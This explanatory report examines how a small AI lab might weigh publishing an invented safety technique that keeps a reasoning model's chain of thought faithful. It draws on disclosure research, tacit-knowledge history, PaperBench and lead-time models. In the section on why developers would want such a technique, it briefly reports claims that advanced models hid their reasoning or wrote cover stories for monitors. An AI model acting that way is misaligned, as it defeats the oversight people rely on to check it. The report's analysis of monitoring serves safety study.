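# What an AI lab can say publicly about a safety technique it does not want competitors to copy

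## Why a lab might hold back a safety technique

AI safety researchers look for ways to build AI systems that do what their developers intend and that people can check and correct. Their work produces both knowledge, such as measurements of how often a system misleads its users, and techniques, such as ways to train a model or monitor it while it works. The companies that build AI systems do much of this research themselves, alongside work to make the systems more capable, and each decides how much to publish.

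Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe a community with strong norms of openness, whose top conferences had begun to demand code and data along with papers. They also observe that researchers often leave out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. A lab has a commercial reason to hold back a safety technique if it also makes a system cheaper to train or better at its tasks, because publishing it to improve everyone's safety would also help competitors.

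The lab in this section is an *independent lab*, an AI developer outside the largest companies, with less compute (the processing power used for training), fewer staff and little power to set the industry's rules. It worries about a *fast follower*, a competitor that does not invent a technique but can rebuild and deploy it soon after learning of it. The follower copies a *construction*, meaning a specific technical design such as a training method, an architecture or a monitoring scheme. A construction is more than a general aim, since anyone can want models to explain themselves honestly without knowing how to achieve it. A description is a *recipe* if a competent team can use it to rebuild the construction without solving its hard problems again. Even one sentence may be a recipe if the hard problem was knowing which approach to try.

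### An invented example

In this invented example, a small lab trains a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers read those steps, known as the chain of thought, to catch a model that is planning something it should not. Reading them helps only if the text is faithful, meaning that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. The lab has found an extra training step that keeps the text faithful. The same step also cuts the compute needed to reach a given test score by a fifth, so the same amount of compute allows a quarter more training. This saving is a *capability spillover*, a gain in general performance that is a side effect of a safety technique.

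Real developers would want the invented step. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a "cover story" for the people who monitor them. Her sources are anonymous and the models unreleased, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Commercial pressure can also lead developers to make models harder to monitor. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, an opinion column, describes "recurrent depth", a method that OpenAI reportedly used in its model Astra. The model passes information through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing out its reasoning. That can make reasoning more efficient, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model. The invented step would remove this conflict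 between efficiency and oversight, so even a company with no interest in safety would want it.

### Six levels of disclosure

The lab could describe its discovery at any of six levels, each adding to the one before. The sentences in quotation marks are what the invented lab might publish.

1. That the technique exists. "We have a training method that keeps a model's written reasoning faithful to what the model computes."
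2. Measured results. "Reviewers who read the reasoning caught 94 of 100 planted deceptions, against 61 without the method, and training to the same score took a fifth less compute."
3. Direction. "The gain comes from comparing the text with the model's internal activity during training, where earlier attempts graded the text alone."
4. Ingredients. "We use a small second network that reads the model's internal activity, a penalty when its reading and the text disagree, and a schedule that introduces the penalty late in training."
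5. Full procedure. "The appendix gives the layers that the second network reads, the formula for the penalty, every setting of the schedule, and the ways in which our early runs failed."
6. Code, data or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). "Anyone may download our training code, the second network's data and a finished model."

A lab can choose which details to disclose within a level. At the second level, it could report the 94 deceptions but leave out the saving in compute, which is the figure most likely to interest a competitor trying to cut costs. The list ranks disclosures only by content. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat timing and distribution as separate choices, so a lab might give the full procedure to one outside reviewer this month and release it to everyone in a year.

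How much each level gives away depends on who is reading. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) covers a similar range of outputs, from basic insights through detailed results, code and data to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. It argues that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but would not have discovered it. The fast follower fits that description. The paper adds that highly capable actors can reconstruct code from a paper, so releasing the code mainly helps weaker ones, and that trained weights matter most to people who cannot pay for the training. These arguments are theoretical, with no measurements to support them. If they hold, the invented lab would gain very little protection against a rich competitor with good engineers by keeping its code private while publishing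 the full procedure.

### Three reasons for silence

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons. A reader cannot tell which details OpenAI withheld to protect its business and which to protect the public. Explanations like this combine three different worries.

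One reason to hold back a safety technique is to protect a commercial lead. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that some safety research makes systems both safer and more capable, and that giving competitors access to the results might put a company at a disadvantage. A larger competitor can save more money from the same technique. Suppose a technique cuts the cost of a training run by 20%. A lab that spends $10 million on a run would save $2 million, while a competitor that spends $1 billion would save $200 million.

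Another reason is that publication speeds up developers who take less care. Conjecture, a small AI safety company, based its secrecy rules on this worry. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that increases the capabilities of "companies, teams, or people without restraint", and warns that such information can emerge from safety work. Its examples of dangerous leaks range from code that trains networks faster to letting outsiders learn that Conjecture is interested in using a faster method already in the literature, because that interest draws attention to the idea. By that standard, the invented lab's second-level sentence, which mentions a saving of a fifth, is already a leak.

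Anthropic, a much larger developer, has given the same reason. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it said it generally did not publish work that improves capabilities, including work that makes language models more efficient, because it did not want to speed up progress. It put methods that train models to be more honest or reliable in another category, "alignment capabilities", and said these are often economically valuable. The invented step belongs in both categories, so a lab could not decide whether to publish it from the classification alone.

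The remaining worry is that criminals or states will deliberately use the technique to do harm. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people can deliberately misuse the methods that bring a model's behaviour into line with its developer's wishes, but it opposes halting the research because badly aligned systems are dangerous too. For the invented step, misuse is the weakest of the three worries. A criminal who trained models would save a fifth of the compute, like anyone else, but would get no particular help from a model that reasons honestly in writing.

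Worries about losing a commercial lead, careless use and misuse have different remedies. A licence fee could make up for a lost lead but would not stop a licensee from being careless. Sharing the technique only with careful developers would address carelessness but hand the lead to the companies best able to exploit it. Preventing misuse requires barriers against people who are not competitors, or a delay while somebody builds defences. A charity with nothing to sell could worry about carelessness and misuse without having a commercial lead to protect.

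### Why only misuse has settled rules

An AI lab that fears misuse can draw on older rules from other fields. Whittlestone and Ovadya point to biology, where specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, and to computer security, which has procedures and institutions for handling dangerous information. One such procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the maker of flawed software is told first and the public later. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues urged AI researchers to adopt such practices and to consider assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern. These practices do not always suit AI, however. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, but nobody can patch people's ordinary habit of trusting voices, which an AI system that imitates a human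 voice exploits.

The same literature mostly leaves out competition between developers. Brundage and colleagues describe threats such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups as real and urgent but beyond their scope. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss careless use only in a short appendix, where they suggest their framework might extend to it.

Withholding a safety technique from a competitor is harder to justify than withholding it from a fraudster. Nearly everyone agrees that fraudsters should not have better tools, but a competitor is a lawful business with its own opinion of who is careless, and a lab that calls its rival reckless profits if people believe it. Rivals also cannot freely settle the matter among themselves, since an agreement about what each will withhold from the market may draw antitrust scrutiny. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety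 Risks* (2025) argues that labs would reduce risk more by coordinating, citing guidelines from 2000 in which US antitrust agencies accepted that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. This supports joint safety research but does not help a single lab decide what to withhold.

Legislation has the same gap. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish certain safety documents, but permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. These grounds cover commercial secrecy and, in effect, preventing misuse. They do not include slowing down a careless rival, though a lawyer might try to fit that under public safety. The bill also gives no guidance on whether a lab should keep a trade secret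 that would make other people's systems safer.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment routinely include a short assessment of whether the technique helps "irresponsible or malicious actors" to misuse AI systems. Because "irresponsible" actors include some careless developers, the assessment would cover misuse by them, but it would not cover a lab's lost sales.

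### The reasons to speak

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders find errors that a lab's own staff overlook, and even Conjecture acknowledges in its policy that asking many people questions greatly helps research. Adoption matters even more, because a safety technique protects only the lab's own users until others adopt it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), from an international conference of AI scientists, holds that certain safety advances offer little competitive edge while serving a common interest, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. (The invented step is a harder case because it saves a fifth.) Openness earns trust, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that it lets outsiders see what projects a lab is running, which they need to hold it accountable. Secrecy can also hurt the lab itself. Many good researchers want to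 publish and will hesitate to join a lab that forbids it, and somebody else may announce the same technique and take the credit.

### Why the choice is harder for a small lab

A large developer that gives away a technique still has its data centres, its customers and its other techniques. Google DeepMind can delay some of its papers and keep selling products in the meantime, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has said little about its methods, has had wealthy investors to fund it. The hypothetical lab in this report may have only this one discovery that a customer or an investor would pay for. If it publishes enough detail for competitors to copy the technique, it could lose the income that would have funded its next safety research.

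If a lab says only that a technique exists, few people have reason to believe it. OpenAI met similar suspicion in 2019, when it delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya recount that one critic suggested the decision was either futile or a way to create hype. An unknown lab can expect more suspicion. Senate Bill 53 forbids developers above its compute threshold from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which gives such statements a little legal weight, but claims from labs below the threshold lack that backing.

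Restraint also puts a small lab at a greater disadvantage. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same result, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This advice is sound if others follow it, but an independent lab cannot make them, and may end up holding back alone while a competitor publishes or quietly deploys the same technique.

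Small teams keep secrets more easily. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of never leaking, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only 21%. For a team of eight, the chance is 66%, assuming that one person's discretion does not depend on another's. But keeping the technique secret would not persuade anyone that the invented lab's claim is true. The evidence that would make the claim believable, such as a detailed account of its training runs or a model whose internals outsiders can examine, is also the evidence from which a fast follower would learn the most.

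## What a competitor needs to rebuild a technique

To copy a technique, a fast follower has to know that it is possible, know roughly where to look, identify the ingredients, and learn the procedure and its settings. It also needs *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that written descriptions leave out and people learn mainly through practice or personal contact, as well as the compute and data to run the technique. The table matches these inputs to the six disclosure levels.

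| What the follower needs | Level that supplies it | In the invented example | Other ways to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing it can be done | 1, with 2 making it believable | A model can reason faithfully in writing | Seeing a product that does it |
| Where to look | 3 | Compare the text with internal activity | Guesswork, or older papers on the same idea |
| Ingredients | 4 | A second network, a penalty, a late schedule | Questions to the lab's staff |
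| Procedure and settings | 5 | Which layers, which formula, which schedule | Trial and error |
| Tacit knowledge | 6, in part | How to recognise a bad run early | Hiring someone who has done it |
| Compute and data | 6 for data and finished weights; none for compute | Enough processors to train a large model | Money |

A better-funded competitor already has money, processors and engineers. Most of what it lacks is listed near the top of the table, among the items a lab's first public statements cover.

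### Knowing that it can be done

A team that does not know whether a technique is possible has to risk spending time on something that may never work. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much above half that pressure. The Canadian defence laboratory that invented it had proceeded by trial and error, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. When it announced the laser in 1970, every other laboratory could learn that the principle did work.

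An announcement can change a competitor's decision even if it contains no technical detail. Suppose that a project to find the invented training step would cost a competitor $2 million and that success would be worth $10 million. If the competitor thinks it has a 10% chance of success, the expected return is $1 million and it doesn't start the project. If a believable announcement raises its estimate to 40%, the expected return is $4 million and it goes ahead.

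A competitor also needs to know where to look. Collins remarks that Origin's first design seems very simple in retrospect, yet a British and a French laboratory that were close behind on a more complicated version had apparently not thought of it. When a technique is simple once someone has thought of it, the third disclosure level reveals most of the invention.

The Nth Country Experiment tested how far a team could get with only published literature and the knowledge that its goal was achievable. The US weapons laboratory at Livermore ran it from 1964 to 1967, and the National Security Archive (2025) has collected the declassified records. Livermore asked two physicists with recent PhDs, and later a third, to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. After about three person-years they had a plutonium implosion design, the harder of the two types used in 1945. One of them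 recalled that a Livermore weapons designer told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicists credited "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built" and the large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors published since 1945.

The experiment showed that a small, able team could produce a credible bomb design from open sources, but nobody built the bomb, so whether the team could have made one was not tested. According to the records, a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and the National Security Archive notes that access to fissile material remains the main barrier. The team was also unusual because its members ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use unclassified computing support at Livermore.

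To avoid accidental hints, Livermore's managers required all communication with the supervising committee to be in writing, so that the physicists could not tell from a committee member's expression that they were on the right track. An AI lab's staff risk giving similar hints when a competitor's researcher suggests three possible directions over coffee and watches how they react.

### Ingredients, procedure and settings

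The hypothetical lab's fourth-level statement lists the technique's parts, but a competitor would still have to work out how to set them. The fifth level gives those settings, roughly as a good research paper does.

Even a good paper is often not enough to rebuild a technique. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reports trying to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at their authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some allowance for differences in measured speed or accuracy. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%). More than a third of the attempts failed, even though nearly all of these authors presumably wanted readers to understand their methods. Some failures may have come from errors in the papers.

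Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten correlated with his success in implementing it. He succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Success also correlated with the presence and style of pseudo-code, an outline of a program's steps. Readability had the strongest correlation, but he measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it, so the correlation partly follows from his definition.

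Attempts to rebuild a technique also succeeded more often when authors replied to questions. This doesn't prove that the replies helped, since authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. Still, a lab that deliberately leaves gaps in a published method should expect helpful email replies from its researchers to fill some of them.

Raff also found that papers with released code were not significantly easier to implement from their text alone. He never used the released code, so this finding gives a lab no reason to think that releasing code is harmless.

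He worked alone, mostly before large language models, and on topics that interested him, so his results don't show what a competitor can do now. A company with a team of engineers and a commercial reason to persist would probably succeed more often.

### What written accounts leave out

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Collins's laser study is the classic evidence that such knowledge matters. In the summer of 1971 he interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers, and he later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Despite a considerable literature on the laser, nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories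 that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

Often nobody had thought the missing details worth writing down. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of someone who builds a laser from a correct circuit diagram and naturally puts the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The laser does not work because the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode is too long. The diagram doesn't show that the two must be close together, but someone who has visited another laboratory knows to build a frame that holds the capacitor near the electrode.

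Written instructions could also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the electrodes needed precise machining. One British laboratory found such machining impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both were completely successful. Collins estimates that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

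Some scientists withheld information deliberately. Collins found that the early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of Origin told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A researcher at a small laboratory said it had to be careful with larger ones, which might pick up its ideas and go ahead faster. The failed attempts therefore reflect both tacit knowledge and ordinary secrecy, and the study cannot separate their effects.

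Fuller articles appeared later. Collins describes one with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, which puts it at roughly the fifth disclosure level. An American university laboratory telephoned the authors to check the tolerances before doing anything else with the article.

A lack of tacit knowledge can delay replication for a long time. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western researchers did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire until 1999, about 20 years after the originals. He attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not been passed on.

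*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important though qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, and later builders would have to reinvent them. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the historical case. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American implosion bomb. The Soviet project had some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the original project took.

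The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union, devastated by war, spent much of that time producing plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument is compatible with the Nth Country Experiment, which ended with a design on paper and so didn't test the skills needed to make a device work.

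A case within the United States avoids the problem of scarce plutonium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how designers at the new Livermore laboratory had all the written knowledge of the older Los Alamos laboratory, but their first two tests still failed. Their choice of unfamiliar designs and materials explains part of the failure. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on.

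He also points out that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that anyone could buy and learn to use.

Machine learning probably depends less on tacit knowledge than laser building does, because much of the construction is software. A program contains every line it needs to run, whether or not its author thinks the line matters, so a copy cannot differ in some unnoticed detail, as a copied laser can when a wire is too long. This is a reason to treat the sixth disclosure level as a large step beyond the fifth, at least for a follower with limited skill. Released code still leaves out some judgement, such as how to clean a new data set, which warning signs to ignore, and which settings to change for a larger model.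 People take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, so a small lab may lose more through one resignation than through a cautious paper.

### Whether AI agents can work from less

AI agents, systems in which a language model writes and runs code largely on its own, could weaken all of these barriers. A competitor might use them to do the trial and error that once took an engineer months. A description that used to have too little detail to rebuild a technique from might then be enough.

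OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference and asked them to rebuild the results from scratch. The rules let the agents browse the web and set no limit on computing, but barred them from using the authors' code. One author of each paper helped write its marking scheme. Together the schemes contain 8,316 requirements, each of which concerns whether the right code exists, whether it runs, or whether the results match the paper.

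The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. The score is a weighted share of the requirements met, with credit for partial work, so it does not mean that the agent rebuilt a fifth of the papers. On a set of three papers, people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while an agent using OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Both models date from 2024, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones, so a competitor's agents in 2026 can do at least this well, and probably much better.

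The agents were better at writing plausible code than at reproducing results. The o1 agent scored 43.4% on a version of the test that graded only the code. In the full test, the agents' finished programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the rules allowed twelve hours, which suggests that many of them did not attempt the experiments at full scale. In 10 of 646 runs, the agents used forbidden sources, which included the authors' code and other people's replications. A competitor's agents would not face this restriction, so they could use any copy already online.

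PaperBench gave each agent the complete paper and an addendum in which the original authors clarified vague points. That is the fifth disclosure level with some of the follow-up questions already answered, so the results do not show whether agents can work from a less detailed description. Testing that would require removing the settings, then the procedure, then the ingredients, and recording how far the scores fell each time.

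Until somebody runs that test, the claim rests on an argument about search. At the fourth level, the invented lab has named the components of its technique but withheld the choices it made for each. Suppose a follower has 40 layers to consider, five plausible formulas and ten possible starting times for the penalty, which makes 2,000 combinations. If each trial on a small model takes an hour on a processor that rents for $3 an hour, the search costs $6,000, and 200 processors finish it in ten hours. An agent that can set up and score those trials would find the withheld choices for less than a month of an engineer's time costs.

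This works only if the follower can tell a good trial from a bad one. The second disclosure level helps with that, because the published figure of 94 deceptions caught out of 100 gives the agents a target if the follower can build a similar test. Settings found on a small model must also carry over to a large one, which they may not.

The argument is much weaker at the third level. "Comparing the text with the model's internal activity" covers many possible designs that nobody can list in advance, so an agent would have to invent good candidates before searching among them. PaperBench provides no evidence on that ability, because its agents were always given the design. A lab has good reason to treat a list of ingredients as if it were the full method when trials take few resources and are easy to score, but it is unproven that a direction alone is now enough.

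### Compute and data

Disclosing a technique doesn't give a competitor more compute, although releasing the trained weights saves it the cost of training. In the nuclear case, a shortage of fissile material could stop a team that already had a design. Compute instead favors the competitor when an independent lab makes the discovery, because the better-funded competitor has plenty of compute and the lab does not.

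Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have estimated how much compute matters compared with private techniques. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected training and test data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

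log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the company effect captures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than other developers' models with the same compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

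Dividing a company effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the power of the result converts the effect into an equivalent amount of compute. Microsoft's effect of about 1.41 means it used compute roughly 60 times as efficiently as the baseline group of small developers.

The study's two main results measure different things. Company effects explain 14 to 18% of the variation in scores among all the models, and 14 to 34% across the different samples that the researchers tried. The other result covers only the best models, where compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between those two models. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects only 0.3, while the part specific to GPT-4.5 that these factors don't explain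 subtracted 1.3.

Private techniques mattered much more for small, cheap models. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of about 15% fell fifty-fold, with company techniques and shared progress contributing about equally. Efficiency also varied within companies. After the researchers adjusted for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile still used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. If companies cannot reliably repeat their own best results, a competitor with a partial description may struggle too.

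The company effect is called "secret sauce," but it includes data, engineering skill and help from larger "teacher" models as well as secret techniques, so it doesn't measure the value of any single technique. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to establish that these companies have any advantage over small developers. The compute figures for many large private models are outside estimates, but the main pattern held when Mertens and colleagues excluded those figures.

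The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, the kind the invented lab trains. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had set aside, frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The percentages may no longer hold in late 2026.

With that caution, the equation gives a rough idea of how much the secret helps the invented lab compete on general ability. Suppose the lab's model would score 50% without the new step. The extra quarter of training that the step allows raises the score to about 52%. A competitor with 100 times the compute scores about 83% without the step and 84% with it. The lab would therefore trail by about 31 points if it kept the step secret and about 32 if it disclosed the step.

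A lab that sells small, efficient models has more reason to keep its settings private, because differences in technique account for more of what its customers pay for. The calculation also leaves out the money the competitor saves on training and the value of faithful reasoning as a safety feature, because an MMLU-Pro score measures neither.

### Patent law's test for a recipe

US patent law has a standard for when a description is good enough to build from. An inventor receives a temporary monopoly in return for teaching the public how to make and use the invention. A patent meets this requirement, called *enablement*, if a person with ordinary skill in the field could make and use the invention from the patent and existing knowledge, without "undue experimentation".

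The leading case is *In re Wands*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1988. It concerned a hepatitis B test that used a particular class of antibodies. The patent office had rejected the claims because producing suitable antibodies was unpredictable. The court disagreed, since the application explained the method and workers in the field expected to screen many cell lines before finding a good one. Under this ruling, experimentation can be lengthy without being undue, as long as it is routine.

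The court listed eight factors to weigh: how much experimentation is needed, how much guidance is given, whether there are working examples, the nature of the invention, the state of existing knowledge, the skill of people in the field, how predictable the field is, and how broad the patent's claims are. Some of these depend on the reader and the field rather than the document, so the same paragraph can fail the test one year and pass it a few years later.

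For the invented lab, the third-level sentence would probably fail this test because it gives a direction with no working example in an unpredictable field. The fifth-level appendix would probably pass. The fourth level is open to argument, since the result depends on whether a search through 2,000 combinations counts as routine. AI agents that run such searches cheaply make it easier to argue that it does. In its remark to Collins about its articles, Origin described a document written to fail this test.

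A lab that borrows the standard from patent law should apply the eight factors to its most capable likely competitor instead of a reader of ordinary skill. That competitor may have some of the best engineers in the field and a budget that makes expensive searches routine, so it could rebuild the technique from a description that would not support a patent.

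## How long a technique stays exclusive

Keeping quiet about a technique delays competitors but does not stop them for good, because employees change jobs, customers study the product, and other researchers work on the same problem. The delay extends the lab's *lead time*, the time between the lab having a working technique and a competitor having an equivalent one. A public description shortens lead time by an amount that depends on how soon the technique would have spread anyway.

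### How techniques spread without publication

Leaks through departing staff are probably the hardest to prevent, because staff have the kind of tacit knowledge that Collins's laser builders could not get from articles. California, where many AI companies have offices, does not enforce most agreements that bar a former employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids that employee to hand over the lab's files or methods. But the lab would find it much harder to stop the employee from warning a new employer off an approach that failed, and that warning may be most of what the competitor needs.

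Investors and suppliers learn about a technique through ordinary business. An investor will ask why a lab's models cost less to train, and venture capital firms commonly decline to sign confidentiality agreements. Some also own shares in a competitor. A cloud provider sees how much computing a lab buys and when, but not normally its code. The evidence that AI techniques leak in these ways is mostly anecdotal.

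A thief can take the full procedure or the code at once, whatever the lab has said in public. Klaus Fuchs's description of the implosion bomb still left the Soviet Union years of work, but stolen training code would run as soon as the thief had enough processors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive information and vetted its staff more closely. The report is evidence of what OpenAI feared, but weak evidence of how often techniques are stolen. A lab of eight people cannot afford comparable security.

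Competitors can also learn about a technique from the products that use it. TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets* describes how thirteen computer scientists recovered one layer of closed models by sending queries through the companies' own interfaces. Both companies then changed their services to hinder the attack. A training step like the invented lab's isn't part of the architecture, so such an attack wouldn't recover it. But buyers would notice that the written reasoning predicts what the model does, and competitors might guess at the saving in compute from a low price.

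A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers, a method called *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that the US government has made such accusations too, including about the copying of chains of thought. The scale remains uncertain because the companies have a commercial interest in making these accusations and outsiders cannot inspect their account records.

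Distillation copies a model's behaviour but not the method used to train it. A competitor that trained on the written reasoning of the invented lab's model would get a model whose reasoning looks just as candid. The original reasoning was faithful to the computation inside the lab's model, but copying it doesn't guarantee that the new model's reasoning is faithful to its own computation. The competitor could therefore advertise the safety feature without having it. Kahn notes that a model that obscures part of its reasoning is harder to distil, but the invented lab could not do this without removing what its customers pay for.

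The last channel is *independent rediscovery*, in which another team develops the same technique without learning it from the first. No security measure prevents this. When the TEA laser was invented, for example, two other laboratories were close behind. Rediscovery is more likely when many teams are working on the same problem, and a lab will tend to underestimate the chance of it because it cannot see other teams' unpublished work.

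### A simple model of lead time

Suppose that a competitor is equally likely to arrive at the technique in any month, at an average rate of *r* per month. A rate of 1/12 means one arrival every 12 months on average. To find the chance that nobody has arrived after *t* months, divide the period into *n* short intervals. The chance of no arrival in one interval is about 1 − *rt*/*n*, so the chance of none in all of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

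chance of still leading after *t* months = exp(−*rt*)

The expected lead is the area under that curve, which is 1/*r*. The table uses invented rates for three of the lab's choices.

| What the lab says | Rate per month | Expected lead | Even chance of having lost the lead | Still leading at 6 months | Still leading at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/12 | 12 months | 8.3 months | 61% | 37% |
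| That the technique exists | 1/8 | 8 months | 5.5 months | 47% | 22% |
| Its direction | 1/4 | 4 months | 2.8 months | 22% | 5% |

A lab's lead on a technique is more likely than not to be shorter than average, because a few long leads pull the average up. If the average is 12 months, a lab that stays silent and plans for a 12-month lead has only a 37% chance of getting it.

If the channels are independent, their rates add up. The silent lab's rate of 1/12 per month might consist of 1/24 for rediscovery, 1/48 for staff and investors, and 1/48 for products and distillation. Closing every channel except rediscovery would then raise the expected lead from 12 months to 24, and secrecy could not raise it further. Rates also add up across independent competitors, so if two of them each acquire the technique at a rate of 1/12 per month, the expected time until the first one has it is six months.

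With the invented rates, announcing that the technique exists shortens the lab's lead by four months compared with staying silent. If many teams were close behind, the lead might be only five months with silence and four and a half with an announcement, a difference of two weeks. A lab working on a fashionable problem may therefore lose less by announcing its technique than one with an idea nobody else is pursuing.

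Under the model, a competitor could have a working copy the day after an announcement, but rebuilding the technique takes some minimum time. If that minimum is three months, a lab that names the direction has an expected lead of seven months instead of four, and its chance of still leading at six months rises from 22% to 47%. A constant rate also implies that a lab that has led for two years can expect as much further lead as it could on the first day, even though by then more people have left the lab and more customers have used the product.

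Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, modelled how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries. In his model, a firm becomes more likely to adopt a technique as more of its rivals adopt it. For an AI lab, the first competitor to deploy a version of its technique may matter more than the lab's own announcement, because that deployment shows other labs that the technique can be copied.

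The model's largest fault is that its rates are guesses. Nobody has measured how much faster competitors develop a technique when a lab publicly names the research direction. If a lab put its own guesses into the formula, the result would look precise but mostly reflect those guesses. The model is still useful for comparing guesses and for checking whether a decision would change if one of them were wrong by half.

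### What surveys of industry found

Economists have measured how fast information about new technology reaches rivals in older industries. In a study published in 1985, Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, they generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

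A competitor that learns how a technique works still has to reproduce it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) found that imitating a product cost about two-thirds as much as the original innovation. Copying was therefore a substantial project in the industries studied, even after the details had leaked, and innovators must usually have kept their lead for longer than they kept the details secret. But two-thirds of a small lab's research costs would be a small sum for a much larger company.

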